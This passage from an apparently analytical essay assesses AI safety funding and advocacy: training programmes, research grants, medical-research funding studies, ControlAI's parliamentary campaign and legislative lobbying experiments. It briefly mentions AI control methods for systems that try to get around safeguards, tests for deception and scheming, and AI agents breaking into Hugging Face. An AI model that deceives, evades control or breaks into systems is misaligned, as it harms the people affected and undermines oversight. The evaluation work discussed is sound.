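Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety work sooner, and that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows. He also said that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. His points are arguments against choosing fellows by lottery, but not against looking up past applicants. How long someone takes to find a first job is also easy to measure.

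Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a better objection, which was that the best three participants in a group of fifteen may account for most of its value, and a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either way, studying borderline applicants would show a funder whether ten more places are worth paying for, which is what funders must decide when a programme asks to expand.

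### New organisations

Some fellows go on to found organisations, so a grant can have effects several steps later. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, thinks the group's research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Part of the founding team of Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, came from Timaeus.

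Resolution started in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution hires well enough and needs the computing, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The founders plan to use AI systems, which can now do original theoretical work, to speed up rigorous alignment research. Their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, gave a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. The whole 2015 competition, which supported 37 teams, cost less than a twentieth of the $160 million.

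Nobody can judge Resolution's results yet, and even when they come it will be hard to know what its founders would have achieved without the grant. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and several other founders come from the institute's alignment team. That team ran the Alignment Project, a research fund whose first 60 awards the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. These people were already working on AI safety, and some were giving out grants for it. The grant's counterfactual effect is therefore what they add by having more money, computing and colleagues, minus what the institute loses by their leaving. That could still be very large, but it is smaller than the value of all the work Resolution publishes.

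### Tests before release

Grants for tests have come closest to reducing risk. Coefficient supported Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, which measures how well AI models carry out hacking tasks, and it supported LAB-Bench, which tests them on skills used in biology research. According to Open Philanthropy, evaluators other than the grantees use both to check new, potentially dangerous models before release.

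Nobody has published a case where a score on one of these tests changed a decision. In 2025 OpenAI found that GPT-5 had reached its internal "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. To credit a grant-funded test with any added safety, we would need to know what OpenAI did differently because of that test, and whether it would have learned the same thing from its own tests. There is also no obvious comparison group, because a company does not release the same model twice. The best available evidence would be a company's internal record of why it delayed a model or added a safeguard. A benchmark also stops separating dangerous models from the rest once every new model passes it.

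Research ideas can spread in the same way. Redwood Research developed "AI control", a set of methods meant to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to get around them. Staff at the UK institute and Google DeepMind have since endorsed the approach, and Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood to expand. Adoption by other institutions is better evidence than a citation count, since they have to commit their own staff time. Even a method that everybody adopts could still fail when a model is clever enough.

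### Evidence from medical research

Medical research has the comparison groups that AI safety lacks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and keeps records, so economists can compare scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won or missed standard NIH grants, using applications from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years. That was a 7% increase, which implies around 14 publications without the grant. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere.

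Some of the 43 papers from 2015 would have appeared without the grants, so the total overstates what the grants added. But a rejected AI safety researcher has had fewer other funders to apply to than a rejected biologist, because one foundation supplied nearly three-quarters of the field's money in 2025. A grant should therefore produce more research that wouldn't otherwise happen in AI safety than at the NIH, although the difference will shrink as other funders grow and companies hire more safety staff.

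Winning a grant can also help researchers in ways that have little to do with their work. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that early-career researchers in the Netherlands who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research money over the following eight years as those who narrowly missed out. If a similar study found that MATS fellows get more safety jobs than applicants who were narrowly rejected, part of the reason might be that employers trust the MATS name. That would still save employers some effort in deciding whom to hire, but it would be a smaller achievement than producing better researchers.

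Comparing individual applicants misses how their discoveries affect other people. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) by studying whole research areas. NIH rules give weight to how an application ranks within its review panel, so two areas with equally good applications can receive different amounts by luck. An extra $10 million for an area led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. In an earlier version of the study, more than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had paid to study.

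That is encouraging for anyone who funds research in the hope that companies will use it. It carries over to AI safety, but an unintended result there may be harmful, such as a more powerful AI model, rather than welcome, as when a cancer grant leads to a heart drug.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, examined how the terms of grants affect scientists' work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change course and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are usually shorter and pay for a project described in advance. The researchers compared Hughes scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated that Hughes support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to more flops. However, Hughes picks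 people it expects to do unusually well, and statistical matching can't fully correct for that.

The result supports giving proven AI safety researchers long, flexible grants. For administrative reasons, the 2015 programme instead paid for three-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan and hire. But most MATS fellows have no record comparable to a Hughes scientist's, and a funder who expects transformative AI in three years can't wait five years to find out which researchers were worth funding.

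In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to NIH calls for research on particular topics, and found that it takes a large amount of funding to change their direction even slightly. That fits the worry about relabelled projects in 2015, because $60,000 a year is far too little to move an established scientist far. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which might more than cover the extra cost. Switching to AI safety may be cheaper than switching between diseases, because a machine-learning researcher can take up a new question without building a new laboratory, but the funder may have to compete with an AI company's salary.

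### Where experts would spend $10 million

None of these studies helps a funder choose between topics. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. Tractability meant how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. These are the top six.

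| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
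| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact order means little. If a fourth person had given the top area a 3 for importance, its product would have fallen to 19.13 and it would have tied for fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area. Such people tend to think their own subject deserves money, so it is less impressive that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. The broader pattern is more believable. Tests and monitoring scored high in many areas with different raters, while abstract theory about how neural networks learn came near the bottom.

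The low tractability scores may be the survey's most useful results now that funders have more to spend. Respondents rated access controls for AI systems at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and most of the other wide gaps between the two scores were also in security. The ratings assumed $10 million in funding and don't measure what $100 million would do, so several areas that seemed intractable at the smaller sum may be worth reconsidering.

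### Whether safety money speeds up AI

One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities, the survey's top choice, would also help companies build more capable models. Critics make the same objection to safety funding in general, arguing that it produces techniques that make AI more profitable and trains people whom the companies then hire.

Some past cases support them. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy in 2015 and sat on the review panel for the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. He argued for advancing 11 doubtful proposals to the second round, of which ten advanced and four won funding. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy listed Amodei's engagement with AI safety as a possible but uncertain benefit of the grant. He later co-founded Anthropic, which now builds some of the world's most powerful AI models. Whether that counts as a benefit or a harm depends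 on one's view of Anthropic. Safety researchers also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made chatbots good enough to sell, and people in the field still disagree about it.

The usual reply is based on where trainees end up. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that one of 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), while about 56 were doing alignment work. MATS would therefore do harm overall only if a capabilities worker did more than about 56 times as much harm as an alignment researcher did good. Two more alumni reported capabilities work after the survey closed, which lowers the ratio to about 19. Alumni who went into capabilities may also have been less likely to respond, and MATS generally counted people on AI companies' safety teams as alignment workers, though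 their work can also help sell a product.

Safety is also the much smaller field. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and a programme adds 80 people to safety and 10 to capabilities. Safety grows by 8% and capabilities by 0.1%. This helps if the danger depends on how well safety research keeps up with capabilities, but it helps less if the danger depends on how soon somebody builds a dangerous system, since even a small increase in capabilities work brings that date closer. Averages can mislead here, as they can for benefits, because one founder of an AI company may matter more than a hundred ordinary hires.

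The objection was probably stronger in 2015, when a few small laboratories were trying to build general AI and one gifted recruit could change their prospects. Companies now spend so much that a dozen extra researchers make little difference to their speed, and the danger depends more on what a grant pays for. Work on predicting what models will be able to do helps a company build a stronger model more than a test for weapons knowledge or better protection against theft, which help little. Resolution has ruled out large training runs, which removes the most direct route to more powerful AI, but any method it finds for making AI systems reliably do what people intend would also make those systems easier to sell.

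## Briefing legislators and officials

Legislators rarely come across AI safety research on their own. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a British parliamentarian's whole team is often two to five people. A briefing campaign takes the research to these offices and asks them to act on it.

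### From an email to a law

Campaigners first write to a legislator's office to ask for a meeting. At the meeting they explain the danger, answer questions and ask the legislator to do something, such as sign a statement. A legislator who agrees may speak out. Some go further and question a minister, call a debate, or propose an amendment or a bill. A bill becomes law only if a majority votes for it, and in Britain that nearly always requires the government's support.

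Some legislators drop out at every step of a briefing effort, starting with the request for a meeting. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, an American campaign group, emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports what happened when the group randomly varied the wording. The emails to 64 offices described the dozen or so people who wanted to attend as political donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them concerned constituents, although they were donors too. More than half of the offices arranged no meeting. When described as donors, the attendees met the member or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% when described as constituents.

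That is eight offices against three, so the true ratio could be well below five to one, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and that is too few to tell whether better access changed anyone's position. Still, AI companies that spend money on elections can probably expect better access to legislators than campaigners who don't.

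A legislator who accepts a meeting and believes what they hear may still do nothing. One British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up concrete next steps much earlier in her conversations.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

García Martínez leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. She began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them attended by the parliamentarian and not just their staff. She asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful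 systems. The statement's opening sentence mentions the risk of human extinction, and the first MPs and aides to see it predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff worked on the campaign and held more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

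At this rate, 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 of the signatures, even if each had been with someone new. Most of the other 47 or so signatories presumably signed by email or before their meeting started, and the evaluation excludes both groups from the rate. Constituents also sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but the evaluators credit those emails with only five to ten signatures.

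ControlAI says it approached every lawmaker in the country. The four legislatures have a total of around 1,700 members, so at most about one in ten accepted a meeting. Those who accepted were probably more interested than the rest, so ControlAI can't expect to persuade half of the others.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because each took a risk that no colleague had taken. She describes steady growth from there to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign started to spread without her. However, the published totals show no acceleration in 2026. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025 and had 125 in early May, a gain of about five a month, compared with seven or eight a month during 2025. It may have already recruited the people who were easiest to persuade, or its staff may have spent more time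 helping existing supporters to act.

Some supporters have acted. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help and co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared.

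In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, make breaches a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

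ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that its work "sparked" the Lords debates. That is plausible, and ControlAI almost certainly prompted the bill, which its own staff wrote. But García Martínez also mentions two other causes of parliamentary interest, sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress, and both would have worried some members without her. None of this has changed the law yet.

### How the campaign compares with others

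The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns. They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on their draft, and much of their data on ControlAI comes from the organization itself.

Four of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with the others because they counted local councillors, voters' pledges, or members of loose parliamentary groups. The table shows the remaining four, with rates calculated from the evaluators' figures.

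| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | about 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
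| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |

The evaluators conclude that ControlAI ranks at or near the top of comparable campaigns for how fast it recruits politicians, and that it has fewer resources than any of them. Its speed ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. ControlAI has recruited about 46 MPs, or nearly three a month. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast.

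ControlAI had the hardest subject. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The People's Pledge, by contrast, called for a referendum that 61% of the public already wanted, and it signed up Boris Johnson within ten days. The evaluators also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for comparison, which makes ControlAI's results more impressive. But they rate its statement as a demanding request, which seems generous, because a Labour MP who signed was asking for binding rules that the Labour government had already promised.

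The number of supporters is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign and got its Climate Change Act three and a half years later, in 2008. By then 64% of MPs had signed a motion in support, about 200,000 people had written to their MPs and more than 100 organisations had joined a coalition. Zero Hour has the support of twice as many parliamentarians as ControlAI and was still campaigning for its bill after more than five years. The MPs who support ControlAI make up about 7% of the Commons. The evaluators call further funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective options available, but they measure recruitment and do not estimate how much a signature raises the chance of a law or lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

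Between October 2024 and December 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the science and technology department, industry had nearly nine times as many meetings as non-industry groups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

This is an unfair measure of persuasion, since ministers are supposed to meet companies and many of the meetings probably had nothing to do with safety rules. But it matters for strategy, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and ControlAI spends most of its time with people outside the government. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, and it plans to build enough support in Parliament that ministers have to respond. The Big Ask worked in roughly the same way, but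 with nine times as many MPs.

### Experiments on persuading legislators

A campaign's own figures can't show what its targets would have done without it. To find that out, researchers have to choose at random whom to brief. A few political scientists have managed to do this in American state legislatures.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment inside a legislature. A staffer for the caucus on veterans' affairs met one to one with 76 legislators and briefed each on about four of 16 veterans' bills, chosen at random. The staffer gave neutral information on what each bill would do and cost, and did not ask for support. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, which the paper reports as a rise of about 60%. That is roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill.

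The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, and hardly affected the rest. One bill had a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about the error were less likely to vote for the bill. Good information can evidently reduce support for a bill as well as increase it, which should worry campaigners whose proposals have weak points.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, covers four more experiments. The first took place in the same legislature a year later. The same staffer briefed some legislators, while others got the same information from an outside advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. The other three experiments were in a north-eastern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet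 their support.

| Experiment | Legislators | Who provided the information | Measure of support | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | 76 | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsoring | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Camp and colleagues, 1 | 81 | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Camp and colleagues, 1 | 81 | Outside advocate, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
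| Camp and colleagues, 2 | 210 | College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Camp and colleagues, 3 | 206 | College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Camp and colleagues, 4 | 196 | Trade association president, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators respond to policy information but are wary when it comes from someone with a cause. The raw percentages overstate the contrast between the staffer and the advocate because, by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills more often than they should have. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer raised support by 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, and that the advocate lowered it by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Neither estimate reaches about twice its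 standard error, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation.

Zelizer's earlier result makes the staffer's effect more believable. The advocate's result rules out a gain as large as the five points Zelizer found, but not a gain of two points.

These findings look bad for ControlAI, whose staff are outside advocates. Yet it reports a success rate near one in two, while Zelizer's trusted insider persuaded about one in twenty. Part of the gap arises because ControlAI counts everyone who signs after a meeting, while Zelizer subtracted the legislators who would have cosponsored anyway. ControlAI also asks directly for a signature, and signing a general statement commits a politician to less than cosponsoring a bill that costs money. Few people would sign ControlAI's statement without being asked, so its meetings probably produced most of the signatures, but it is unclear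 what those signatures lead to.

The bills in all these experiments already had sponsors and nearly final texts. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding which problems to take up and what a bill should contain. ControlAI mostly works at this stage, on a subject that many of its targets had never thought about.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that tested interest in AI by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices in partnership with an AI think tank. Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than emails that only described the think tank, and emails that told a story got 34% more. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more. That is encouraging for anyone trying to get a first meeting, but an office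 that engages with an email may still be far from supporting a law.

How campaigners contact legislators also seems to matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points, but only if they took the legislator's aide out for a meal instead of meeting at the capitol. In another experiment, by Alan Yan, phone calls from an interest group had no effect, while calls from constituents may have helped. García Martínez also recommends accepting an MP's offer of coffee, even if the queue is long.

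The experiments best support her claim that interest spreads between colleagues. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) describes legislators as taking cues from one another. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the effect on a briefed legislator's colleagues was about 60% as large as the direct effect. By his figures, 100 briefings would win five cosponsors directly and about three more through colleagues.

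Nobody has run a randomized experiment on votes for a major AI law. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) uses a statistical model, not random assignment, to estimate how lobbying affects votes in Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, and finds modest effects. It also finds that groups tend to lobby members whose districts already favor their positions, so a record of favorable votes is weak evidence of a lobbyist's influence.

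### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried to take a bill directly to Congress. It wanted a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate powerful AI models, along with emergency powers for the government and stricter liability. Because it knew this was ambitious, it also drafted smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

Its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and eight larger briefings that reached over 150 aides. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Three offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

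The campaign failed to get Congress to pass the licensing system, although two years is not long for a bill of that size. The edits are the best evidence that it had some influence, because they changed bills that legislators intended to introduce. How much the edits mattered depends on whether those bills pass, and the group's staff have said they don't really know what their impact was.

When the group ran out of money and closed in 2025, its supporters blamed the high standards that funders had set for advocacy. Funders worried that clumsy advocates might make AI safety a partisan issue or exhaust the patience of the offices they visited. The group had built relationships with both parties partly to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

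The group had also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early over its direction. People who know the funders have said that these mistakes mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. Both explanations can be true, since a funder with doubts about advocacy will be quicker to drop a group with staff problems. The group's congressional contacts lost their value when its staff dispersed, a year before many members of Congress suddenly wanted to talk about catastrophic AI risk.

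### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

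Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but some were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists the proposals. Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee.

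For about a week, a federal AI safety law looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. The draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

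The leaders showed less urgency. The House had only four more days of business before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI law. President Trump said he wasn't worried about extinction and remained opposed to regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives his position as one reason for the lack of consensus.

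Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the election. Two weeks later, talks between Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three serious bills on advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. But it is still a discussion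 draft, and most of its rules would take effect 18 months after it passed.

Another of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. The Center for AI Policy had proposed something similar. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since governments license many other dangerous products.

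The White House moved faster. Its AI task force told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But no law backs the demand, so a later administration could drop it without a vote.

### Whether briefings had prepared Congress

Events clearly set off the response. Members reacted within days of Coxon's post and two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sanders said that one purpose of his private briefing for senators on 16 September was to discuss the break-in, and one of his speakers, Ajeya Cotra, had investigated it (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Coxon and Hubinger may also have been more convincing than any campaigner, because they had worked on the technology and had something to lose by speaking. This fits the idea that legislators trust insiders more than advocates.

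Earlier briefings could still have influenced how members responded. A frightened legislator who already has a bill, or knows whom to call, can act sooner than one who has neither. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026), one of the group's leaders, and the Center for AI Policy had reached many others before it closed. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed without any comparable scare.

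But the people who were most ready in September had mostly become so in other ways. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI started its campaign. Some earlier warnings also seem to have backfired. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. García Martínez found that blunt talk of extinction didn't stop British politicians from signing, but she heard mainly from those who had agreed to meet her.

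Events were probably the main reason Congress paid attention, and briefings may have improved some of what members then proposed. Neither was enough to get a law past leaders who didn't want one. That is a reason to brief the few people who control the timetable, even though they are the hardest to reach.

The effect of earlier briefings would not be hard to study. ControlAI and the former staff of the Center for AI Policy know which offices they had briefed before September, and members' reactions are public. Comparing those offices with similar ones that had not been briefed would be a start, though offices that accepted a briefing were probably more interested to begin with.

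A campaign could avoid that problem by contacting offices in random order, since it can't reach all 535 members of Congress at once anyway. Suppose a tenth of unbriefed offices and a fifth of briefed ones respond to the next alarm. About 200 offices in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Center for AI Policy held twice that many meetings in two years.

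## Training and placing people who advise from inside

In the experiments with state legislators, a staffer who already worked in the building won support for bills, while an outside advocate did not. A funder who accepts this finding can train people who already hold office or help people who understand AI get jobs as advisers.

An adviser on staff is there every day and hears about decisions while they are still open. The boss has seen how the adviser's earlier advice turned out and knows how far to trust new advice. Advisers also draft bills and orders, and in doing so they settle dozens of small points, such as which AI models a reporting rule covers. Busy colleagues leave most of them unchanged.

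In return for access, the adviser owes loyalty to the employer, not the funder. A campaigner can make the same demand at every meeting, but a senator's adviser has to help with whatever the senator wants, including things the funder opposes. Confidentiality also stops advisers from reporting much of what they did, so the funder loses most of the evidence of what the grant achieved.

The best measurements come from American judges, who publish their decisions and usually receive their cases by lot.

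### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

In November 1976 the law professor Henry Manne taught economics to 19 federal judges, having hoped for 25, for two and a half weeks at a resort in Key Largo, Florida. His Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, paid all their expenses, and the teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Butler (1999) recalls in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* that instructors spread out among the tables at meals to steer the conversation towards economics. Butler used to direct the centre and is a close friend of Manne's, which is a reason to discount his praise, but his attendance figures come from the centre's lists.

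Manne cut the course to two weeks, and it had more applicants than places until the late 1980s. By 1990, about 40% of sitting federal judges had taken it. According to a list from August 1998, 364 active and senior judges had completed the course, and 220 of them had also taken an advanced course on statistics and other quantitative methods.

Pro-business foundations and large companies provided the money. Manne once asked eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that discussed antitrust law at length, and all eleven gave it.

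Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated what the course changed. Judges who never attended make a poor comparison group, because they already differed from attenders and their rulings were moving at a different pace. The three economists instead compared attenders with colleagues who attended in other years. Manne admitted people in order of application and moved late applicants to a later session, so the exact year depended partly on luck. In simplified form, their model is:

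Y<sub>ijct</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> + α<sub>ct</sub> + γZ<sub>jt</sub> + ε<sub>ijct</sub>

Y is the outcome of case i before judge j in court c and year t, such as a vote against a regulator. The term α<sub>j</sub> accounts for everything about the judge that stays constant, and α<sub>ct</sub> accounts for everything that affected the whole court that year. Z is 0 before the judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, γ is the effect of the course, and ε is the variation left unexplained. The table gives γ for the five or six years around attendance.

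| Outcome | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal-court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Appeal-court votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 percentage points | 6.7 |
| Conservative appeal-court votes in economic cases | +30.4 percentage points | 13.0 |
| Conservative appeal-court votes in other cases | +5.9 percentage points | 7.4 |
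| Prison sentences in trial courts | +6.1 percentage points | 2.8 |

The judges wrote more like economists and ruled against regulators more often. The second finding is less secure because, in most versions of the analysis, attenders' votes on these agencies were already shifting in the three years before the course, so some judges may have signed up because their views were changing. When Ash and colleagues account for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, that earlier shift disappears and the effect of the course remains. But the effect does not hold up when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

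The prison result should worry a funder, because anyone who teaches decision-makers a way of thinking has limited control over which decisions it will change. Manne's curriculum gave little attention to criminal law, and economic theory could just as well have led judges towards fines or shorter sentences. Yet the judges who attended sent more people to prison. On antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his corporate donors, the main analysis had only about 100 cases, and its estimates are too noisy to interpret.

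Ash and colleagues suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply an effect of 5 percentage points by the 40% of appeal judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate, which uses all years of data, has a standard error of 7 points, so the true contribution could be zero.

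Even if the effects are as large as the table suggests, a course for politicians would probably achieve less. Federal judges serve for life and have wide discretion in close cases. A minister who spent two weeks learning about AI might be in another department a year later, and would still have to follow the government's line.

### The same donor in the law schools

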